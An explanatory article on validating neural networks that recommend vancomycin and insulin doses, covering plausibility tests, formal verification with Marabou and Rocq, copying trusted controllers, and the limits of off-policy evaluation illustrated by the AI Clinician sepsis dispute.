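A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input can move the output in only one direction. The developers of a vancomycin network could use the same method to make sure that a higher creatinine never increases the dose. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Kushner and colleagues' study, 61% of the constrained network's predictions were within 20% of the true value, compared with 63% for the basic network.

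The constraint prevents predicted glucose from rising when insulin increases, but it still allows the prediction to stay the same. The constrained network responded less strongly to insulin than the other two. Its design also limits the response, because insulin can lower the prediction only by reducing the output of units that can't go below zero. Once they all reach zero, more insulin has no effect. The network could therefore predict nearly the same glucose after an overdose as after a large but appropriate dose.

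### The same fault in newer models

Researchers were still finding this error in 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested several networks on data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes by adding 2 units of insulin to the input at times when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL. A forecast passed if the predicted glucose fell or stayed the same. The table compares the results with each network's error in forecasting glucose 30 minutes ahead, in periods with complete insulin records.

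| Model | Median error (mg/dL) | Forecasts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 15.81 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.23 | 71% |
| Convolutional network trained to agree with physiological equations | 16.24 | 85% |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 17.52 | 1% |
| Physiological equations alone | 18.89 | 100% |

The GRU had the smallest error but predicted higher glucose after extra insulin in most cases. The slow action of insulin can't explain this, because an unchanged forecast counted as a pass. The equations passed every time because their form ensures that extra insulin never raises predicted glucose, but they were the least accurate.

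Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the response. In the network trained to agree with the equations, 2 extra units of insulin lowered the one-hour forecast by a median of only 3.9 mg/dL. Adding 2 units to the input for insulin still active from earlier doses lowered the forecast by just 0.36 mg/dL. A test that checks only whether the forecast falls would not detect how weak these responses are.

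Nobody can observe what would have happened to a real patient after a different dose, so Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, used a simulator. They ran each virtual patient through the same four hours several times, with identical meals but different insulin. When they changed the background insulin, five neural networks and a simpler statistical model, ARIMAX, predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 4.7 to 9.5% of cases. Most models did better with extra single doses, with up to 85.7% correct.

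Namazi and Shakeri suspect that the models learned from the way pumps respond to glucose. The simulated pump gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising, so more background insulin tended to be followed by higher glucose (a correlation of 0.45), even though insulin lowered glucose in the controlled comparisons (−0.93). The researchers say these figures don't establish a single cause. ARIMAX had the same error, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

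A model could get the direction right and still choose the dose poorly. For extra single doses, ARIMAX predicted the direction correctly more often than any other model, but it chose the best of 14 options in only 6.25% of episodes, compared with 31.25% for the best network. A single fixed option, which the researchers picked with hindsight, was the best choice in 47.5%. The simulator could identify the best option because it had information about future meals, which no real controller has.

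The error also appears in models of general medical records. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a network that generates sequences of clinical events and got insulin's effect on glucose wrong. The paper attributes this to confounding by indication, in which a model associates a drug with the problem it was given to treat. A similar error could occur with vancomycin. Doctors reduce the dose when kidneys fail, so a network that predicts kidney injury might learn that low doses cause it.

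Developers can penalise wrong responses during training. Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026) do this for insulin and carbohydrates in *Interventional Flow Matching*. They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model has learned true causes and effects, and that a model can rank treatments correctly while responding too weakly.

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient built from ten small networks, each representing one part of the body's handling of glucose, insulin or carbohydrates. The team checked each network with the paired-copy method. Two passed, and the other eight had only tiny errors, such as 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose. To match a particular person, the team added another network that also adjusts the predicted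 glucose. They did not check this network, so it could reverse a response that the other ten get right.

### Recalculating the exposure independently

A network can pass all these tests and still recommend the wrong dose for the constructed patient. For vancomycin, the pharmacist can check the dose without the network by dividing the daily dose by the clearance to get the exposure. A dose of 3,000 mg a day gives an exposure of 500 mg·h/L at a clearance of 6 litres an hour, but 1,200 mg·h/L at 2.5 litres an hour.

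*Clinical Guideline Highlights for the Hospitalist* (Murphy, Tang Girdwood and Scheetz, 2020) summarises the current American guideline, which dates from March 2020. The guideline sets the target of 400 to 600 for serious infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, and assumes an MIC of 1 mg/L. The dose therefore meets the target at the higher clearance but gives twice the upper limit at the lower one. According to *Multi-center prospective population pharmacokinetic study*, exposures of 600 or more are associated with a greater risk of kidney injury, which could reduce her clearance further.

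At a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour, she needs between 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 and 600 × 2.5 = 1,500 mg a day, at most half of the recommended dose. For patients with acute kidney injury, Montefiore advises clinicians to consider basing each dose on a blood level instead of using a fixed schedule.

Her exposure would take two to three days to approach 1,200, because at this clearance her body needs about 14 hours to remove half of the drug (again assuming a volume of 52 litres). The pharmacist can therefore use the calculation to spot the problem before most of the drug has built up.

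Clearance is hard to determine because an estimate from creatinine may be out of date. Two vancomycin levels give a more direct estimate. If the level is 30 mg/L two hours after an infusion ends and 20.4 mg/L eight hours later, the rate of removal is ln(30 ÷ 20.4) ÷ 8 = 0.048 per hour. Multiplying this by an assumed volume of distribution of 52 litres gives a clearance of 2.5 litres an hour. If the true volume were 40 litres, the clearance would be only 1.9 litres an hour.

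### When the expected answer is wrong

Plausibility tests require knowing how the dose should respond to the patient's data, and the right dose doesn't always rise or fall steadily. Early in sepsis, the kidneys may clear vancomycin faster than usual, but they clear it more slowly if they begin to fail. The right dose may therefore rise and then fall as the illness gets worse. A tester who expected a steady rise would reject a correct network, and a developer who made the network monotonic in severity of illness would build in an error. Developers should use such constraints only for relations that hold in every patient, such as the one between clearance and the dose needed for a given exposure.

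An independent calculation can also share the network's mistakes. If the constructed patient's record still contains yesterday's creatinine, both the network and the pharmacist's formula may treat her clearance as 6 litres an hour. They would then agree on 3,000 mg a day even if her true clearance were 2.5 litres an hour. Methods that keep a network close to a trusted model have the same problem, because if that model is wrong about a patient, they keep the network close to the wrong answer. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) describes one such method, which guarantees that the network stays within a set distance of the trusted model. An artificial pancreas is one of its three test cases.

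The recalculation is most useful when it uses information the network didn't have, such as a new blood test. Vancomycin levels are especially helpful because they reflect how quickly the patient is removing the drug, but the recorded sampling times have to be correct. If the nurse took the constructed patient's samples six hours apart but recorded eight, the patient's true clearance would be 3.3 litres an hour instead of 2.5, and her exposure would be about 900 instead of 1,200, which is still too high. A similar timing error in a patient closer to the target range could lead the pharmacist to reject a suitable dose or accept a harmful one.

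## Proving that a limit holds for every permitted input

Plausibility tests and recalculations check one record at a time, so a network can pass thousands of these checks and still recommend a harmful dose for a patient whose record nobody tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Kushner and colleagues used a form of it to search for inputs at which extra insulin raised predicted glucose. Developers can also use it to check a dose limit and, with more work, a whole course of treatment.

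### Searching the whole range for a counterexample

Suppose a tiny network recommends vancomycin from one input, the concentration already in the blood. It recommends 1,500 mg at concentrations up to 20 mg/L, takes off 100 mg for each further mg/L, and recommends nothing from 35 mg/L upwards. Each 100 mg raises the patient's concentration by up to 1.45 mg/L, and the hospital wants it never to exceed 40 mg/L. (The network and the boundary are hypothetical.)

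A tester tries starting concentrations of 5, 15, 25 and 35 mg/L. Adding the largest possible rise gives 26.8, 36.8, 39.5 and 35 mg/L, so the network passes all four tests. But at 20 mg/L it still recommends 1,500 mg, which could take the concentration to 41.8 mg/L, above the limit.

A solver searches directly for numbers that satisfy the network's formulas, the permitted input range and the opposite of the desired property (a total above 40 mg/L) all at once. This network has two units. One calculates how far the concentration is above 20 mg/L, the other calculates the dose, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. This gives three cases: concentrations up to 20 mg/L, from 20 to 35, and above 35. Within each case the total changes linearly with the concentration, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The solver finds the violation at 20 mg/L and returns that input.

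If the developers lower the threshold from 20 to 15 mg/L, none of the cases violates the limit, so the limit holds for every concentration from 0 to 40 mg/L, including values that no tester would have tried.

A larger network has too many cases to list. Sirman and colleagues' vancomycin network has 192 hidden units, which can be active or inactive in more than 10⁵⁷ combinations. Solvers reduce this number by calculating bounds on each unit's total. If a unit's total can't be positive for any permitted input, the unit always outputs zero, and the solver can discard every combination in which it is active.

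Checking single doses doesn't show that a course of treatment is safe, because each dose changes the drug concentration that the network receives as its next input. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) addresses this problem for controllers in general. Its method starts from a control rule already proved safe. For a car following another car, the rule might always permit full braking but permit acceleration only under certain conditions. A solver then checks whether the network always chooses an action the rule permits. If it does, the safety proof for the rule also applies to the network.

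### From one dose to any number of doses

Vancomycert (June 2026) divides the work in a similar way. A solver checks the network, and a separate proof covers what happens in the body over time. Sirman and colleagues begin with the one-compartment equation for an oral dose:

C(D, t) = [D × kₐ ÷ (V × (kₐ − kₑ))] × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

C is the concentration that a dose D produces after time t, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ, which equals clearance divided by V. The concentration rises until t = ln(kₐ ÷ kₑ) ÷ (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

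At a clearance of 6 litres an hour and a volume of 52 litres, the constructed patient's elimination rate is 0.115 per hour. If she absorbed the drug at a rate of 1 per hour, a 1,500 mg dose would peak after 2.4 hours at 21.8 mg/L. Dividing that peak by 15 gives the figure of 1.45 mg/L for each 100 mg.

The network must satisfy one condition whenever it chooses a dose:

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safety boundary

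With a boundary of 40 mg/L, a dose of 1,500 mg is acceptable at a current concentration of 15 mg/L, because the sum is 36.8 mg/L. At 20 mg/L the sum is 41.8 mg/L, which exceeds the boundary, so the largest acceptable dose is about 1,380 mg. The condition is slightly cautious because it counts the current concentration in full, although the body will have removed some of that drug before the new dose peaks. In the first case, the actual peak would be about 33 mg/L.

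Once the rates and volume are fixed, the peak is simply the dose multiplied by a constant. The condition is therefore linear, as the solver requires. Sirman and colleagues used a solver called Marabou to check it for every combination of inputs in these ranges:

| Input | Range covered |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0 to the safety boundary |
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cell count | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
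| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

The proof for the whole course of treatment uses induction, which extends a result from each step to the next. At the first dose, the condition keeps the concentration within the boundary. Suppose that it has stayed within the boundary up to some later dose. If the interval between doses is at least the time to peak, all the earlier doses have peaked, so their combined concentration can only fall. The new dose can add no more than the gap between that concentration and the boundary. The concentration therefore stays within the boundary until the next dose, and the same argument then applies to every later dose.

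Sirman and colleagues wrote this argument in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Sirman and others, 2026) describes the same system and reports that the Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The team also included the safety condition in the network's training. The solver then confirmed that no violations remained, whereas the penalties in the AI Clinician's training had only made hazardous choices less frequent.

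Other tools follow a controller and its surroundings step by step, but their approximation errors build up. According to Daggitt, they rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. That might be enough for vancomycin, since a two-week course at two doses a day has 28 doses. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a proof that holds for any number of steps is more valuable there.

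The induction works for any method of choosing doses that satisfies the condition. A hospital could therefore enforce the condition as a hard limit outside the network and get the same guarantee without verifying the network. Verification also shows that the network will never break that limit, so the system will never have to reject its dose for that reason, which matters most in a closed loop.

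Two technical details weaken the link between the solver and the proof. Marabou can't handle some strict inequalities, so the team checked the condition separately for concentrations within 1% of the boundary. In that range, the network only has to keep its dose below a tiny amount that the proof counts as zero, so a real pump would also have to round such doses down to zero.

Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole result. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have written a program that checks Marabou's proofs independently. Daggitt expects developers to be able to build such checks into the system.

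### Drug already in the blood

The condition for the first dose includes any drug already in the patient's blood, so this starting concentration determines the size of that dose. The later calculations leave out the starting concentration because Sirman and colleagues define the total concentration as the sum of the contributions from the doses the network has chosen.

Suppose the constructed patient starts at 20 mg/L and receives 1,300 mg. Twelve hours later, about 7 mg/L remains from that dose and 5 mg/L from the drug she started with. Her real concentration is 12 mg/L, but the formula gives 7 mg/L. If the network received the calculated value, the condition would allow a second dose of up to about 2,270 mg. The formula predicts that this dose would keep her below 40 mg/L, but her concentration would peak at about 42 mg/L.

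This gap looks easy to close by adding the drug already in her body at the start to the total as an extra term. The induction would still work as long as that term only falls. The term could rise for a while if she had taken a dose shortly before treatment began, so the proof would also need to assume a minimum time since that dose. In practice, measuring her blood before each dose would avoid the problem, because the measurement includes all the drug present.

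Sirman and colleagues describe their sum as an overestimate, reasoning that the body removes drug faster when the total concentration is higher. But in a one-compartment model with elimination proportional to concentration, adding the separate doses gives the exact total. The sum therefore has no safety margin to make up for the missing drug.

### Rates and volumes that the proof takes as given

The Rocq argument works for any positive absorption and elimination rates, as long as they differ, but the solver checks the network for only one set of numbers at a time. In Daggitt's example, the absorption rate is 3.5 and the elimination rate is 4.5, without units. Half the drug would disappear in about 9 minutes if these are rates per hour, or in 3.7 hours if they are per day. Neither fits the constructed patient, whose body needs about 14 hours to remove half the drug when her clearance is 2.5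 litres an hour. The solver would have to check the network again with her own elimination rate, and again if her kidneys got worse.

The elimination rate matters most if the hospital calculates her concentration instead of measuring it. Suppose the software still uses a clearance of 6 litres an hour after her clearance has fallen to 3. On a schedule of 1,500 mg every 12 hours, the calculated concentration before each dose settles at about 11 mg/L, and every dose easily meets the condition. The proof is correct for a patient with healthier kidneys, but her real concentration settles at about 31 mg/L before each dose and peaks at about 51.

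With a measured concentration, developers could remove both rates from the condition. In this model, a dose can't raise the concentration by more than the dose divided by the volume, however quickly the body absorbs or eliminates the drug. For a volume of 52 litres, each 100 mg can raise the concentration by at most 1.92 mg/L. At a measured concentration of 15 mg/L, the largest permitted dose would fall from about 1,720 to 1,300 mg, but the limit would no longer depend on knowing how well the patient's kidneys work.

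Volume is harder to remove. In the simulation that produced the training data, it varied with each patient's age and weight. The solver's check covers weights from 50 to 100 kg but uses a single volume, because a varying one would make the condition non-linear. The constructed patient's volume is 52 litres, or about 0.7 litres per kilogram. At the same ratio, a 50 kg patient would have a volume of 35 litres, and a given dose would raise her concentration by about one and a half times the calculated amount. Developers could run the check with the smallest volume they expect in any patient, but the network would then have to give larger patients less drug than they could safely take.

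### Oral doses and simulated patients

Sirman and colleagues model oral treatment and suggest that their method would suit any oral drug. But doctors give vancomycin into a vein for a serious infection like the constructed patient's, because the gut absorbs very little of it. An infusion of 1,500 mg over 90 minutes would raise her concentration by about 26.5 mg/L, compared with 21.8 mg/L in the oral calculation. If she started at 17 mg/L, the dose would meet the oral condition with a calculated total of 38.8 mg/L, but her actual peak would be about 41 mg/L.

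Even that figure may be too low, because in the one-compartment model the drug spreads through the whole volume instantly. In the body, vancomycin takes time to move from the blood into other tissues, so its concentration in the blood at the end of an infusion is higher than in the model. More detailed models include this delay, but Sirman and colleagues chose the simpler one because it is easier to verify.

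The training data consisted of about 2,400 dosing decisions by a rule-based program, which treated 50 simulated patients every 12 hours for 24 days. The safety proof doesn't depend on whether those decisions were good, since the solver checks the finished network. But the proof is no evidence that the network treats infections well, and the team did not evaluate how well it does. A network that recommended almost no vancomycin would also pass, because the property sets no minimum exposure.

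The permitted ranges also leave out many patients. Some people with severe infections have a low temperature, and chemotherapy can reduce the white cell count well below 7,500 per microlitre. Even a normal count is often below that figure, so a patient could leave the proven range by recovering. The software would need to detect when a patient is outside the range and stop recommending doses, or the developers would have to extend the range and run the check again. They would also have to rerun the check whenever they retrained the network.

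### Copying an algorithm that people can inspect

Engineers can also make a network easier to trust by training it to copy an algorithm they already understand. They can then run both on the same inputs, including invented ones, and compare the doses.

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to approximate the output of an insulin controller based on model-predictive control, which searches for the dose that gives the best predicted glucose. The network, called the neural-net artificial pancreas, does not repeat the search. According to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), it needed only a sixth of the controller's computation, which would make it easier to run inside an insulin pump.

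In the trial, 15 adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours at a hotel, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. Neither system caused a serious adverse event. Before the trial, researchers had tested the network only in computer simulations, while 49 people had used the original under supervision, according to the consent form, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023). The trial was too small and short to reveal rare failures.

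Given identical inputs, the network and the original differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour, or 0.62 units over a 20-hour session. This average doesn't rule out a large difference for one person. If it covers one session for each of the 15 participants, the network could have matched the original for 14 of them and given the other 9.3 extra units (15 × 0.62) in a single evening, which could cause severe hypoglycaemia. Nothing suggests that this happened. The average also doesn't limit how much the two could differ on inputs that weren't in the comparison.

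The largest difference between the network's dose and the original algorithm's would be more informative, but engineers can measure it only for the inputs they try. To establish it for every permitted input, a solver would need formulas for both the network and the original algorithm. That is difficult when the original searches for the best dose at each step. It may be more practical to prove a simpler property of the network, such as that it gives no insulin below a certain glucose level.

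The same group later developed AIDANET, a system meant to control glucose without the user announcing meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a pilot of a smaller version in six adults, who spent a week using it and a week on their usual care. Their glucose was in the target range 66.4% of the time with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* lists the planned safeguards as about 36 hours at a hotel, followed by a remotely monitored week at home.

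Rodrigues and colleagues report that the smaller network takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. On past data, 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the earlier version's by less than 0.0317 units, and there was no difference when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Both results are more useful than an average, particularly the second, because it covers the most dangerous range. But the review gives no limit on the difference for the other 1%, which is about three doses a day if the system makes a decision every five minutes. An excessive dose at a normal glucose level can also cause hypoglycaemia an hour or two later.

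Researchers have since tested AIDANET in more people. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, compares it with participants' usual pumps in 34 adults and adolescents at three sites. Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials up to July 2026, but the most recent trials they included are from 2025.

Some newer work goes beyond copying an existing algorithm. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a registry entry from May 2025, describes a planned trial in 16 adults that adds a component trained by reinforcement learning to AIDANET. Because that component learns from a reward, there is no original algorithm to supply the expected dose. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, suggests that in the near term machine learning may make proven control methods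 more efficient instead of replacing them. If so, engineers would still have an original algorithm to check the network against, but they would also have to find any faults in that original, because an accurate copy would reproduce them.

### Choosing what to prove

A proof covers only the stated property in the stated model of the body, so developers need to choose a property that matches the harm they want to prevent. A limit on dose size would not have addressed the error in the networks that predicted higher glucose after extra insulin. Similarly, Vancomycert's property limits the vancomycin concentration at each moment, while current guidelines set a target for daily exposure.

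The hypothetical patient could be harmed even if every assumption in the proof were correct. Suppose her clearance is 3 litres an hour, the software uses that value, and the network recommends 1,000 mg every 12 hours. Her concentration before each dose settles at about 20 mg/L. The next dose adds at most 16 mg/L, so the total reaches about 36 mg/L at most, below the limit of 40 mg/L. But her daily exposure is 2,000 ÷ 3 = 667 mg·h/L, above the target range.

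Lowering the boundary doesn't solve this problem. To keep daily exposure at or below 600 by limiting concentration alone, the hospital would need a boundary of 600 ÷ 24 = 25 mg/L. That would rule out 1,500 mg every 12 hours even if her clearance were 6 litres an hour. At that clearance, the dose gives the right exposure, but her concentration peaks at about 30 mg/L. Developers could prove a limit on exposure directly, but the proof would depend on her clearance, which is the value the hospital is least certain of.

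## Evidence from past records, simulated patients and trials

A neural network's vancomycin doses can stay within every limit and change correctly with creatinine, yet still cure fewer infections than the doses doctors would choose without it. Checking whether patients do better on its doses requires evidence about patients, ranging from old records to randomised trials. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) ranks this evidence in roughly the same order as the table below and warns that a high score on historical data does not show that a policy will improve care.

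| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past doses | How often the model agrees with clinicians | Whether either dose was right |
| Off-policy evaluation | An estimate of outcomes under the model's doses, if the records contain everything that influenced treatment | The effect of doses that clinicians rarely gave |
| Simulated patients | How the system behaves over many doses, including dangerous ones | Anything missing from the simulator's equations |
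| Silent trial (the model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its doses) | Whether the software works with live data | Whether its doses help |
| Supervised use without a comparison group | Whether staff can use it, and its common harms | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | The average effect of using the system | Rare harms, and effects in other kinds of patient |
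| Monitoring after launch | Results in everyday use | Why those results change |

Off-policy evaluation uses records of real patients, which only show outcomes under the doses they received. A simulator can simulate the effect of any dose, but because its patients aren't real, its results aren't always stronger evidence.

### Estimating results from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would have performed, using records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. A common method, importance sampling, relies on cases in which the clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

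estimated value = (1 ÷ N) × Σ wₙRₙ

N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is the outcome of patient n, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. The weight wₙ is a product with one factor for each decision in that patient's record:

factor = probability that the policy chooses the dose given ÷ probability that clinicians choose it

Both probabilities are for patients in the same recorded state. If the policy recommends exactly one dose for each state, the numerator is 1 when the clinician gave that dose and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore makes the whole weight zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate.

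Few patients' records match a network's recommendations through a long series of decisions. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, trained a neural network to dose fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, and found that clinicians had given exactly the recommended combination in 31% of samples. If the figure were 30% in every four-hour block, independently of the other blocks, the share of records that match for a full day (six blocks) would be 0.3⁶ = 0.00073, or about 7 in 10,000. Over three days, it would be about 4 in 10 billion.

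Each of the seven matching patients has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.3)⁶, or about 1,372, to make up for patients who dropped out. If six survived and one died, the estimated value is 1,372 × (600 − 100) ÷ 10,000 = 69. But if 10 patients had matched by chance and all survived, the estimate would be 137, which is above the highest possible value of 100.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In this example the weights are equal, so the result is the average outcome of the 7 patients. That average is 71 with one death and 43 with two, so one patient's outcome changes the estimate by about 29 points.

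In real records, matches are not independent. A stable patient who needs neither drug can match a policy of no treatment for many blocks in a row, while doctors keep adjusting an unstable patient's doses. Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

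Other methods use more of the data but depend more on a model. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, trains a model to predict the future reward of following the policy from each state, so it can learn from records that only partly match the policy. Estimates that rely on a model can be far too high. When Gottesman and colleagues estimated a policy's value from a model of how patients' states change, they got about 70, although a policy under which no patient died would score 50.

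### Causes that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. But doctors also act on what they notice at the bedside. If a patient looks grey and confused and nobody writes it down, the data contain the doctor's decision but not the reason for it. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them.

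A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. A drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 10% to 8% in patients who look well and from 40% to 32% in patients who look ill. Among a thousand patients with identical records, half look ill, and doctors give the drug mostly to them.

| | Deaths among those who looked well | Deaths among those who looked ill | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
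| Received the drug | 8 of 100 | 128 of 400 | 136 of 500 (27%) |
| Did not receive it | 40 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 500 (16%) |

An analyst with only the records finds 27% mortality with the drug and 16% without it. A policy trained on these records would withhold a drug that helps everyone. Adding a million similar records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every such cause, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they base their decisions on.

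Their own sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no examples of minimal treatment in these patients, so it rated that option above treatments with known poor results.

Even recorded severity can distort the result if it affects the reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint from the company JLK, used the records of 44,894 patients to test policies that choose between drug combinations after a stroke. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, which depends heavily on stroke severity. Fitted Q-evaluation scored one policy 0.0101 higher than the physicians on the reward scale (p = 0.0002).

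Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and used only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Rhee estimated that this correction might also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but the advantage fell by three quarters. A standard check for unrecorded confounding had not detected the problem because it does not examine the reward.

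### The AI Clinician and the dispute over its results

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of a dosing policy on past records. The researchers developed the policy, called the AI Clinician, from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar measurements, which are the policy's states. The policy's 25 actions are the possible combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

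For each state and action, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. An algorithm then searched for the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The result is a table of 750 recommendations, so the AI Clinician is not a neural network. Researchers have since trained neural networks on the same task, and evaluating them raises the same problems.

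The team built 500 versions of the policy, chose one by weighted importance sampling and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. These patients counted as survivors if they left hospital alive. The policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

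If the reward is +100 or −100, with no discount for delay, those values correspond to mortality of about 8% under the policy and 22% under the clinicians. A difference that large would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had failed.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) warned in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in most of the 500 versions in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the evaluation largely ignored patients who had died despite good treatment, because it gave no weight to hard cases in which the policy differed from the doctors.

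They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one block. The record may then show a normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and an algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. In their example, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for several hours, and the policy recommended no treatment.

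Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient is weak evidence. The patient's doctors had tolerated a mean arterial pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours, probably for reasons outside the record. That is a fair defence of the policy, but it also shows how much can be missing from the records.

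Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling had evaluated the no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given. This shows that the AI Clinician's policy does not amount to giving no treatment, but the patients whose treatment happened to match it may still have been less ill than the rest.

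They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had made the recommended choice, so the policy mostly avoids untried treatments. But if clinicians agreed with a policy in only 5% of blocks, fewer than 2 records in 100 million would match it for a whole day, so there can be enough records to learn about a treatment but too few to evaluate a sequence that includes it.

Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept and described four-hour blocks as a coarse compromise. Three of its developers also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), in which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues advise readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really used, and whether the policy will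 behave as intended in future care. They conclude that past records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so their doses are far from the recommendations of any policy that mostly recommends small ones. Lin and colleagues nevertheless relied on this comparison in 2023, reporting 11.6% mortality for exact matches and 15.7% overall. They acknowledged the criticism, but their further analysis compared the same kind of dose gaps for both drugs together.

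Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared it with several deliberately crude policies. The table gives the best average value each policy reached in 250 repetitions.

| Policy | Best estimated value |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 53.3 |
| Random treatment | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with 48 variables | 90.4 |
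| No vasopressors | 91.2 |
| No drugs | 92.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with 6 heart and lung variables | 97.3 |

Drudi and colleagues concluded that heart and lung measurements are especially valuable for choosing treatment. The scores for the crude policies make this hard to accept, because a method that scores random treatment far above doctors' decisions can't show that any other policy is better than those decisions. Picking the best of 250 repetitions explains part of the problem, since it favours lucky results. Using a cautious estimate did not solve it, as the lower end of the no-drug policy's 95% confidence interval was still 91.3.

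The developers planned to test the AI Clinician in UK hospitals, according to *AI clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. Festor and colleagues later retrained it to make fewer hazardous choices, again using past records. Other researchers have begun to study how such advice changes doctors' decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose treatments for patient cases, and experts' ratings determined which choice was best. Such a study can show whether advice leads doctors to choices that experts rate more highly, but not whether patients live longer.

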